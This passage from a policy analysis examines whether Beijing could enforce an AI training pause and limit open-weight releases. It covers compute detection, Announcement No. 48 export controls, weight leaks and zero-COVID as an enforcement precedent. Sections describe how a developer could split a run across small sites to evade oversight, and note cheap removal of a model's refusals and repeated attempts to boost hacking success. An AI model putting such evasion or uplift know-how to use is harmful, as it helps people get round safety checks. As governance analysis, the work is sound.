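The chips would draw about 45 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, which includes the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, and assumes everything runs near full load. At the one kilowatt per chip assumed in earlier examples, they would draw 32 megawatts.

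For mining, take the October 2025 estimate of 145 exahashes a second, or 145 million terahashes. A fairly modern machine uses about 20 joules per terahash, so the total is

145,000,000 × 20 joules a second ≈ 2.9 gigawatts

The newest machines need about 15 joules and those from 2020 about 30, so the figure could be between 2.2 and 4.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling. The June 2026 estimate of 115 exahashes would give 2.3 gigawatts.

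Hidden mining therefore uses something like 60 times as much power as the secret training run. Even if China cannot or will not stamp out the mining, it could stop the whole run by finding the one building that holds the 32,000 chips. Mining is harder to stop because each machine guesses on its own, so miners can divide their work among as many sites as they like. If the average hidden mine drew 2 megawatts, there would be about 1,450 of them, and closing one would remove less than a tenth of a percent of the hidden mining.

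A training cluster is also harder to move. Miners used to truck their machines across China twice a year and set them up in fairly basic sheds. Training chips need fast connections to one another and steady cooling, so a developer that lost its site would probably need months to build another.

Still, size alone does not guarantee that Beijing will notice. At 1.3 kilowatts per machine, the mines in Fuzhou would have drawn about 200 megawatts, more than four times as much as the training run, yet the city's leader concealed them for years. Hiding them was easier then than it would be now, because many local governments were openly courting miners. But a city that had put much of its budget into a data centre might be just as protective of it.

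The developer would also be harder to detect than the miners were. Every mine is illegal, so an inspector only has to establish that a site is a mine. AI data centres are legal, and 45 megawatts is only about 0.2% of China's data-centre capacity. Neither a visit to the right building nor its electricity meter would show an inspector what the chips were doing. Training on a single site also doesn't require ongoing contact with anything like a mining pool, so the method that worked in Jiangsu would not detect it.

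Electricity data would therefore be good for finding a large undeclared cluster but poor for detecting a forbidden training run in a known one. Beijing could enforce a complete pause by cutting the power, as Sichuan did, but this would also cut off every chatbot and business that used the same chips.

### Splitting the run between sites

A developer can make the run less conspicuous by taking longer. Spread over a full year, the run would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, though rivals would move ahead in the meantime.

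It can also split the chips among several data centres. Ten sites would draw 4.5 megawatts each. With about 80 sites, each would stay below the level at which a new project needs an energy review, even if it ran all year. At that size, the sites would look much like small bitcoin mines.

They would have to keep exchanging results, though. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their adjustments to the model after every step. For the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, that means sending roughly 200 gigabytes. If a step took ten seconds, each site would need a connection of about

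200 × 8 / 10 = 160 gigabits a second

Few customers rent lines that fast, and those in China would nearly always have to rent them from a state-owned phone company. A larger model would need even more bandwidth.

Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained small models on eight separate groups of machines that communicated about 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. The same reduction would cut the 160 gigabits to about a third of a gigabit, an amount an ordinary office might use. It is less clear how well this would work for a frontier model spread over dozens of sites, and the developer would probably lose some efficiency.

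Splitting a training run among a few big sites weakens the contrast with mining only slightly, because each site is still large and the developer probably owns or rents them all. Splitting it among 80 sites weakens the contrast a lot, but the developer would still need 4,000 servers and staff at every site who kept quiet. Inspectors who found one site could also follow its connections to the others. A company like Alibaba could cheat more easily by using a few of the large data centres it already runs legally.

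### Orders not to buy Nvidia chips

Beijing has never publicly ordered an AI company to switch off its chips, but since 2025 it has told several not to buy certain ones. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Bloomberg reported in August that officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them and had begun tests with server makers, but called off the tests after the order.

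Companies appear to have obeyed, judging by Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the three months to April 2025, but only about $50 million in the three months to October. The US government caused part of the fall by blocking the chip in April, but large orders did not return after it began granting licences again in August.

Obeying was fairly cheap, however. Developers could still use better chips in Southeast Asia or buy them on the grey market.

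Beijing's order on state-funded data centres went further. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state money had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. This is the closest Beijing is known to have come to ordering the removal of AI chips from a building. No one has published how many chips were removed, so the order is poor evidence of compliance. It also applied where the state had the most influence, since the state was partly funding the projects.

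The H200 chip was a harder test, because Chinese developers badly wanted it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep the chip out, and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Two weeks later Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. At the end of February Nvidia still had no revenue from those sales.

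The companies seem to have waited for permission, at least for chips that would arrive openly through customs. Beijing gave way, apparently because it did not want its own developers to fall behind. It would face the same pressure under a limit on total compute, with more at stake. Its orders restricting imported chips at least helped Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, and developers could buy Chinese chips instead. A compute limit would not leave them that option.

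## Stopping the release of open-weight models

A compute limit or a pause would limit the models Chinese companies train in the future, but it would do little about the ones they have already published. Beijing can probably stop its companies from publishing new weights, but it cannot recall those already released, so the value of any later limit depends partly on what developers release before it takes effect.

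### How capable and widely used the models are

Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models came from China, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That July, the South China Morning Post reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had recently become the first Chinese language model to rank in the world's top three on leading benchmarks (Shen, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed later that month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model in the world, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) ("Chinese open-source models reach a new height in parameter count").

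Luong found that by March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models. These variants range from serious products to quick experiments, so the number is a better measure of how far the models have spread than of how much people rely on them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to find out how people use Chinese open models before acting.

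*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the UK and US governments rated recent top Chinese models significantly behind the frontier in offensive cyber skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. JPMorgan's analysts had put Kimi K3 close to the US frontier overall. Both judgements could be right, because a model can write good software and still be poor at breaking into a well-defended network. Hacking ability matters more when a government is deciding whether to allow a release. But the testers measured the model roughly as Moonshot published it, and other people can continue to improve it.

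### Why nobody can take weights back

If Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot could delete its download pages and Chinese cloud companies could stop hosting the model. But anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy that doesn't expire and runs without a connection to Moonshot.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies kept circulating.

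A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, The Straits Times reported.

The cost of hardware limits who can use the biggest open models, though less than one might hope. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up

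2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could barely hold the model. Two rented servers with eight H200s each would hold it comfortably and cost about $50 an hour, at $3 per chip per hour. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, but someone who wants one working cyberattack doesn't need the capacity to serve many customers.

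### Getting more out of a published model

People can improve published weights in several ways, and all of them cost much less than training the model did.

The cheapest method is to train the model to stop refusing requests. In 2023, researchers did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

Further training can also add abilities. DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, according to 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) ("8 trillion: Liang Wenfeng joins the race for size"). DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, mostly by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. That took about 147,000 more chip-hours, or 5% of the original amount. V3 scored 39% on a hard American mathematics competition, and R1 scored 80%. Because V3's weights were public, anyone with enough chips and skill could have attempted something similar.

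Users can also spend more computing power each time they run the model, by letting it reason for longer or try again. Suppose a model finds a working way into a particular computer system on only 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This works well for hacking, because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, but much less well when checking an answer is slow or dangerous, as with a recipe for a pathogen. Real attempts also often fail for the same reasons as each other, so the true figure would usually be lower.

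All these methods have diminishing returns. At some point, a developer who wants a much better model has to train a new one from scratch, and nobody knows exactly how far a model like Kimi K3 could be improved before then.

### What a pause could still restrain

If Beijing imposed a pause in early 2027, it would stop a generation of much larger models. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek's founder has told investors the company plans to build one with 8 trillion parameters. Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion, and ByteDance is already training a model that may reach 10 trillion.

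A Chinese pause would not stop a company in California or Singapore from training Kimi K3 further. Beijing could also forbid this work inside China, but smaller training runs are easier to hide. So the best open models would keep improving for some time after the pause began, and much of that improvement would happen where China has no authority.

A limit on open-weight releases has something like a deadline, because no later order can undo the release of a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A pause on training keeps most of its value even if it starts six months late, because the next model can still be stopped. A late limit on releases matters a little less for cyber skills, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair software flaws before attackers with an old model exploit them, at least where someone maintains the software.

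### Talks with the companies

The commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026 about foreign access to their best models. Officials from the planning agency also attended. Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect at all.

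The same account describes a three-tier scheme that Chinese legal experts proposed at a separate meeting in May on regulating open-source AI. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced technology would require a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models off public release or restrict them to use within China. In practice, restricting a model to China would mean keeping its weights private, because weights that anyone in China could download would soon spread abroad.

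The ministry was still consulting companies later in July, and by then the proposals also covered training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Officials made the proposals because they wanted to stop valuable technology from leaking abroad and were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, against China.

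### Announcement No. 48

The commerce and science ministries published their proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned or restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban companies from exporting 14 of them and require permits for the other 26.

An annex gives the detailed thresholds. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer on the draft, lists the main restricted AI technologies.

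| Restricted technology | Threshold in the draft |
|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
| AI agents | At least 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once, 200 tools |
| AI chips | Designs at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
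| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

The outright bans cover models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the category most sensitive for national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

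The controls are looser than the thresholds suggest. A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters, in answers published by ifeng, that several kinds of export would get automatic permits, so companies could in most cases export as soon as they filed. These include open-sourcing AI technology and supplying computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. Two things would be exempt: technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model.

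A company would need a permit to run a restricted model on servers abroad, but could get one automatically if it owned the servers. So the controls would be tightest when a Chinese company privately transfers its best model to a foreign customer. Publishing the same model to the entire world would be easier, which makes little sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. The ministry may mainly want to know what is leaving the country without hurting an industry it is proud of. The spokesperson said the ministry had listened to the main companies before drafting the list, which may help explain why it is so mild.

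### Which models would cross the line

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 both have more than 2 trillion parameters (Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion), according to Beijing News' *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026) ("Models keep getting bigger: how can Chinese computing power adapt?"). DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which would put it below the size threshold, but it would still be covered if it ranked high enough.

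The compute threshold is much harder to reach, because these models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small share of the parameters work on each token. The rule of thumb for training compute then counts only the active parameters. V4-Pro has 49 billion of them, so to reach 10²⁶ operations DeepSeek would have had to train it on

10²⁶ / (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 340 trillion tokens

That is far more text than developers normally use. If the share of active parameters stayed at 3%, DeepSeek's planned model with 8 trillion parameters would have about 240 billion active ones and would reach the compute threshold at around 70 trillion tokens. The threshold may therefore start to matter with the next generation of models.

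Developers could stay under the parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is presumably meant to catch this, but it is awkward to apply to a new open model. Before the release, officials would have to accept the developer's own scores or run the tests themselves, because nobody else outside the company can evaluate the model.

### Registration since October

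One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting anything on the list. This also applies to exports already under way. The duty covers selling technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting the company that owns it come under foreign control, as Manus did. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

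*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the registrations a state-media account attributed to DeepSeek and MiniMax covered open releases as well as licensing for overseas use. Token Runner notes that MiniMax confirmed its own registration in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October. This is much better evidence than the state-media account alone, because a listed company could get into serious trouble for inventing a registration.

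Still, registering took two large developers almost no effort, and neither had to hold back a model. The form asks who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. For an open release, an accurate form would list everyone as a recipient. Companies also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Public comment closed on 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue or an amended draft when Token Runner checked on 28 October. The permits depend on the final text, and the ministries could still change how it treats open releases.

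### Has Beijing judged the risk acceptable?

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing "certainly has the ability to stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights". He concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they let all three go ahead.

The claim that the Chinese government could stop these releases is convincing. Only about ten companies can make such models, a release is public by definition, and the same companies dropped planned purchases of Nvidia chips when officials told them to. Local governments are also unlikely to hide a release, because a release nobody hears about would be useless to the company.

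Webster's conclusion about officials' judgement is weaker, because a government can let something happen without considering it. The registration standard for chatbots doesn't test whether a model can help with hacking or weapons, so officials may not have known how risky these models were. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Graylin and colleagues, even as news reports said Beijing was considering restrictions. Webster's conclusion will be stronger for future releases, because developers now have to tell the ministry in advance about each release on the list.

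Webster doubts that Beijing would change its mind because dissidents used open models to organise against the Party, though many people expect this. Even with AI, anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. A threat to China's own computer systems seems a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might decide, as the United States had, that models approaching Mythos's abilities were too dangerous to release, especially as open models.

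That decision may come soon. Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions of Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If one succeeded and published the weights, criminals and foreign intelligence services could use the model to attack Chinese banks and power grids.

### Reasons to keep releasing

Releasing open-weight models has been good business for Chinese developers. BOFIT explains that they hope companies building on a free model will pay them for cloud services and support. Webster adds that publishing a model attracts investors and talented staff, and helps developers that are short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own hardware. A ban on releases would force developers to either turn users away or move chips from training to serving them. Luong argues that wide use also speeds up development,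 because outsiders improve the models, which attracts more users.

The diplomatic reasons may matter more to Beijing. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi said that countries must encourage open source, and presented a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. The commerce ministry has since promised the members easier access to Chinese AI technology. If Beijing then closed its best models, it would look much like the American government, which it criticises for hoarding technology. Xi also called for better measures against loss of control in the speech, so he could reverse course without contradicting himself, but governments and companies that had built on Chinese models would still feel cheated. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, describes the anxiety that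 the October draft alone caused among them.

The commercial reasons for releasing open weights could weaken over time. DeepSeek has taken outside money and hired a bank to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to 虎嗅网, and its new shareholders may question why it gives away its best product. If the leading companies closed their models on their own, Beijing could ban releases with little harm. A ban would be harmful now, and Beijing would probably impose one only after a frightening incident or a dangerous test result.

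### Leaks

A ban on releases would also have to stop people from leaking the weights. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second, the compressed version of Kimi K3 would take

1.4 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ ≈ 11,000 seconds

or about three hours. It would also fit on a hard drive that costs less than a good dinner for four. While companies publish their best models anyway, nobody has much reason to leak one, but a ban would give foreign spies and disgruntled engineers a reason. A training limit can survive one violation if inspectors catch it halfway. With weights, one successful leak is enough, and it is permanent.

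At the talks in the summer, officials discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak AI technology, according to one of Reuters' sources. This would frighten engineers, some of whom already need permission to travel, but it would do much less against a foreign intelligence service or a hacker the company never notices. Technical measures are better protection. Companies can limit access to a few people, prevent servers from sending out large files, and set alarms to detect attempts. Anthropic delayed a training run partly to do such work, but Chinese laboratories that have always planned to publish their weights have had little reason to invest in it.

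The companies themselves probably wouldn't leak their models on purpose. They publish models to win customers, investors and recruits, and an anonymous leak would bring them none of these.

Beijing could expect its developers to obey a ban almost completely, but it should still assume that a weight file might get out. That risk may be tolerable for a ban lasting a few months, but it would grow over several years unless security improved a great deal.

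### Could an export permit serve as a safety permit?

Washington has used export controls in roughly this way. It lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable after new safeguards were in place, The Straits Times reports, but Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations in July.

China's system has some features that a safety permit would need. It applies before release, when officials can still prevent harm, and its thresholds would catch most of the models worth worrying about. The spokesperson also named AI that writes and alters malicious code as a reason for the controls. Exporting such technology would be banned, and AI that helps to find software flaws would need a permit. It is unclear how the ministry would treat a general model that excels at both tasks. If it read the ban broadly, it could already stop anyone from publishing a Chinese model comparable to Mythos.

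But a permit that companies receive automatically screens out nothing. To make it a safety permit, the ministries would have to take the most capable models off the automatic track and require companies to submit results from tests for dangerous abilities before each release. They would also need a rule on what counts as failing and, like the Cyberspace Administration, outside experts to check the results. The two ministries have said they will keep adjusting the catalogue, so they could make most of these changes without a new law.

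The commerce ministry would be an odd choice to run the export permit system. Its job is trade, and it would have to tell Alibaba that a model the company had spent a year building was too dangerous to publish, perhaps while an American rival was releasing something similar. The permit would also cover only the transfer of technology abroad. A developer could still train a dangerous model, use it internally and sell foreigners access through an API without an export permit.

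## How long a costly policy can be kept up: the zero-COVID years

A pause on training might have to last for years, but many Chinese campaigns fade within months. Sulphur pollution returned soon after inspectors left, and bitcoin miners came back once officials lost interest. But the party-state kept up zero-COVID, its attempt to stamp out every outbreak of the virus, from January 2020 to December 2022. It did so at enormous cost, then dropped the policy in about ten days.

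### Neighbourhood staff, health codes and mass testing

Six days after locking down Wuhan, where the outbreak began, Beijing sent emergency orders straight to the lowest levels of urban government. An and Zhang (2024), in *Pandemic State-Building*, describe how these orders made neighbourhood organisations, which had held very little power, the main enforcers of the policy. By law they are self-governing bodies for residents, but their staff now traced contacts, registered visitors, sealed buildings, helped people in quarantine and sent figures to their superiors every day. They worked through a grid system, which divides a neighbourhood into small blocks and makes someone responsible for each.

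Officials used a smartphone pass called the health code to decide whom to stop. Green meant the holder could travel, yellow meant they had met an infected person, and red meant they had tested positive. People had to scan a code to enter shops, offices, trains and housing compounds, so officials could trace almost anyone to within a city block. Neighbourhood staff could also block a resident's code until they took more tests. Sometimes staff put a camera outside the door of someone quarantining at home, and in the strictest cases they sent people to a central facility for two weeks.

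Cities tested their entire populations, often repeatedly. Over one weekend in August 2021, Wuhan tested 11.3 million people and found nine local infections, Fortune (2021) reported. Laboratories can do this by mixing several people's swabs in one tube and retesting them separately only if the tube is positive. With ten people to a tube, Wuhan would have needed about

11,300,000 / 10 + 9 × 10 ≈ 1.13 million tests

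The method saves work only while the virus is rare. If one person in ten has it, about 65% of the tubes come back positive and laboratories have to retest most of the city.

Officials who let an outbreak grow often lost their jobs. Beijing punished about 3,000 in or near Wuhan in the first four months of 2020. At least 75 more faced punishment during the Delta wave in summer 2021, according to Global Times' *75 Chinese officials punished for ineffective management* (2021). In August 2022, more than 100 officials in Tibet lost their posts or received reprimands within a month, Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post.

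These punishments also seem to have frightened officials elsewhere. *Battle to Survive* (Guo and Grépin, 2024) compared 131 reports of punishments in central state media, from May 2020 to September 2022, with a weekly index of how strict each province's controls were. After a burst of punishments, provinces tightened their controls even if they had punished nobody and had no new outbreak. They also cut economic support for people the controls had hurt. Provinces near the punished officials reacted most, though this may partly reflect fear of the virus, which was also closer. The pattern still helps explain why zero-COVID didn't fade as the pollution inspections did. In 42 of the 126 weeks studied, officials could read in the national media about a colleague who had just been punished.

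### Two good years

The policy worked very well until the end of 2021. By then, mainland China had reported about 100,000 infections, compared with more than 50 million in the United States. China's official death toll for 2020 and 2021 was 4,820. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an independent estimate of about 17,900 excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times). That is about 1.3 per 100,000 people, compared with a global average of 120.3. At the global rate, China would have had about 1.7 million excess deaths.

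The estimate comes from a model because China had not published full death records, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of dozens to change the conclusion. Zha, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that China also brought three large Delta outbreaks under control in the second half of 2021, even though the outbreaks had spread to more than ten provinces.

For most people outside the affected cities, life was fairly normal. The economy grew, and anyone who doubted the policy could see on the news that the pandemic was worse abroad. Because the policy put little burden on most people and had an obvious benefit, Beijing could keep it up much more easily than in 2022.

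### Omicron

The Omicron variant, which reached China around the end of 2021, spread much more easily. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, controls can shrink an outbreak only by preventing more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

If R, the number of people each case would infect without controls, is 3, controls must prevent two-thirds of infections to stop an outbreak from growing. If R is 10, they must prevent nine-tenths. A neighbourhood that had contained earlier variants could therefore fail to contain a more infectious one with the same precautions.

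Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, at first sealed individual buildings instead of whole districts. Neighbouring provinces soon found cases from Shanghai and asked Beijing to step in, according to the Associated Press's *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives*. Officials expected the city's lockdown to last eight days, but it went on for two months. Residents complained of hunger. China's economy grew by 4.8% year on year in the first quarter of 2022 but barely grew in the second.

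Local governments paid for most of this at a bad time. The political scientist Minxin Pei notes that they account for about 86% of public spending, and that income from the funds that receive their land sales fell by nearly 27% in the first eight months of 2022. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, estimates the direct cost from the health budget. Health spending rose by almost 18% that year, about 12 percentage points more than other large items. On a 2021 budget of roughly 1,910 billion yuan, the extra cost was

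0.12 × 1,910 ≈ 229 billion yuan

or $33 billion. This is probably too low, because some of the spending on enforcement came from other budgets, and it leaves out lost output altogether. An estimate based partly on satellite images of night-time lights puts lost output at 3.9% of GDP in 2022, which would be nearly 5 trillion yuan.

Hospitals owed money to testing companies because local governments had run short of cash, according to Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero COVID policies* (2022). Some of the companies cheated. In May 2022 Beijing police began investigating a private laboratory accused of mixing more people's swabs in each tube than the rules allowed, which saves money but can hide infections. That November, health officials in Lanzhou said a laboratory had reported positive results as negative. Nobody has published a good estimate of how common such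 fraud was.

### Officials who did too much

Many local officials went further than Beijing asked. In April 2022, Shenyang made travellers from abroad spend 28 days in quarantine and another 28 under monitoring, while the national rule was 14 days and 7. This made sense for the officials, who could lose their careers over an outbreak but rarely did over an unnecessary quarantine.

City leaders' ambition for promotion made this worse. They generally can't be promoted after about 58, so those approaching that age have the strongest reason to impress their superiors. Gong, Yan and Zhao (2023) found in *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* that these leaders reacted more strongly to new cases and kept controls in place for longer. The effect was weaker in richer cities, where leaders had more growth to lose.

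Local expertise also affected the size of lockdowns. *When Capacity Encounters Crisis* (Xia, 2023) reports that cities with fewer medical workers relied more on large lockdowns, while those with more could use small ones. Provinces without AI experts might likewise enforce a pause by shutting down whole data centres, and the businesses that depended on them would soon complain to Beijing.

Some officials used the zero-COVID controls for other purposes. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned the health codes of more than a thousand people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. After a public outcry, the city punished those responsible. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) reports that one of them was back in a senior post two years later.

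Zhengzhou officials also hid a lockdown in the autumn of 2022, confining a city of over 10 million people without any announcement while reporting only a handful of cases. Workers fled Foxconn's huge iPhone factory there on foot in late October, and new recruits clashed with police over pay in November.

On 24 November an apartment building fire killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where many residents had spent more than three months under lockdown. Many people believed the controls had slowed the rescue or trapped the victims. Officials denied it, and one said the victims had not tried hard enough to escape, according to Fortune (2022). Protests spread from Urumqi to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the next few days. Some protesters called on Xi to resign.

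### An exit nobody had prepared

The government had a plan for ending zero-COVID, but did not use it. In March 2022 a committee of experts gave the State Council a report of more than 100 pages, the Associated Press found. The report proposed vaccinating more old people, adding intensive-care beds, stocking up on antiviral drugs and trying out looser rules on the island of Hainan. The Shanghai outbreak followed, and then the Party congress in October, at which Xi was to receive a third term. Scientists who urged the government to start preparing were ordered to keep quiet until the congress was over.

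Local officials did not dare to prepare on their own either, because a mayor who bought extra fever medicine could have looked disloyal. Pei points out that the Party published accounts of only three Politburo Standing Committee meetings in 2022, and that Xi defended zero-COVID at all three. In May, Xi called for a struggle against anyone who questioned the policy.

Xi made the first adjustments on 10 November, less than three weeks after the congress. The health authorities published 20 measures that shortened quarantines and narrowed lockdowns, but Xi insisted that zero-COVID would continue. Local governments could not tell what he wanted. Shijiazhuang, a city near Beijing, stopped mass testing and reopened, then brought back strict controls days later.

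Pei thinks Xi decided to abandon zero-COVID at an unannounced meeting on 27 November, during the protests. The evidence is indirect. A week later, for example, a district of Hangzhou reported that its leaders had studied the "spirit" of a Standing Committee meeting, and its notice did not use the term zero-COVID. On 7 December the health authorities abolished most testing, compulsory central quarantine and the use of health codes for travel. An earlier plan would have started the reopening only after the legislature's annual meeting in March, according to a health official quoted in Zheng's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*.

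People disagree about how much the protests mattered. Several state employees told the Associated Press that the protests triggered the exit from zero-COVID. Pei gives more weight to money and Omicron, and thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Pei's view seems right, since infections were already rising fast before the fire and the police put down the protests within days.

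It is also unclear whether Beijing meant to open up completely. The Diplomat (2023) argues that it wanted to return to more precise controls, but that local officials dropped controls altogether. The Associated Press describes a leadership that had become more eager to end zero-COVID than its own experts were. In both accounts, local governments abandoned a three-year policy almost as soon as the pressure to enforce it stopped.

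About 80% of the population caught the virus within six weeks, by the official estimate. Many old people had received too few vaccine doses, and pharmacies ran out of medicine. Modelling by scientists at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere suggests that better preparation could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths.

### Counting the dead

China reported 59,938 COVID deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January, and about 81,000 by the end of January. Independent estimates are far higher. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths.

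The lowest estimate of excess deaths comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023), which measured how often people searched online for words related to mourning and funerals. Raphson and Lipsitch counted obituaries from academic institutions. The highest estimate comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which combined both methods. It compared deaths among current and retired staff at three universities with deaths in earlier years, then used searches for terms such as "crematorium" to extend the result to every province.

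Jha, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, asked 8,004 people about deaths in their families. Death rates among people over 60 had roughly doubled in December and January. In normal times about 675,000 people of that age die each month, so two months at double the rate gives

2 × 675,000 = 1.35 million excess deaths

| Estimate | Data | Excess deaths | 95% range |
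|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and Yin | Web searches | 0.71 million | Not given in the review |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Obituaries, towns and cities only | 0.92 million | 0.43–1.45 million |
| Jha and colleagues | Family survey | 1.35 million | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and web searches, ages 30 and over | 1.87 million | 0.71–4.43 million |

All four rest on little data. Jha and colleagues base their doubling on 50 deaths, compared with about 24 expected, and Xiao and colleagues base their estimate on 203 deaths at the universities. Fung and colleagues rate all four as having a high risk of bias.

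Official records from Zhejiang province give a useful check. In the first quarter of 2023 it cremated 171,000 people, compared with 99,000 a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *China deletes data on Covid-19 deaths* (2023). Zhejiang has 65.8 million people, so if the rest of the country was similar, the national increase was about

(171,000 − 99,000) × 1,400 / 65.8 ≈ 1.5 million

Experts interviewed for a New York Times article in the NZ Herald reached about the same figure, but warned that other provinces may have differed. The calculation also leaves out December. The true death toll was probably between one and two million, more than ten times the official count.

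Part of the gap comes from definitions. The official figure covers only COVID deaths that hospitals confirmed, while excess deaths include people who died at home, or of a heart attack because the hospital was full. Beijing did not explain this difference and withheld other data. The health authorities stopped their daily reports on 24 December, according to Asia Society's *China's Missing COVID-19 Data*. The Peninsula reported that the civil affairs ministry left cremations for the last quarter of 2022 out of a report that usually includes them. Zhejiang deleted its figures within days of publishing them.

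The state did, however, publish totals consistent with a large wave of deaths. Jha and colleagues note that the statistics bureau counted 10.4 million deaths from all causes in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2023, compared with an average of 10.0 million in 2018–2020. Some of the rise comes from an ageing population. Beijing seems to have dealt with its failure mostly by withholding figures and using a narrow definition of COVID deaths, and much less by systematically inventing numbers.

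Some numbers were still absurd. Pei found that the health authorities reported 4,128 infections on 23 December, a day they later identified as the peak of the wave. Reported infections had also fallen during the two weeks around the Party congress and then doubled the week after, either because officials had tightened controls for the congress or because someone had held the figures back.

### Capacity, attention and bad news

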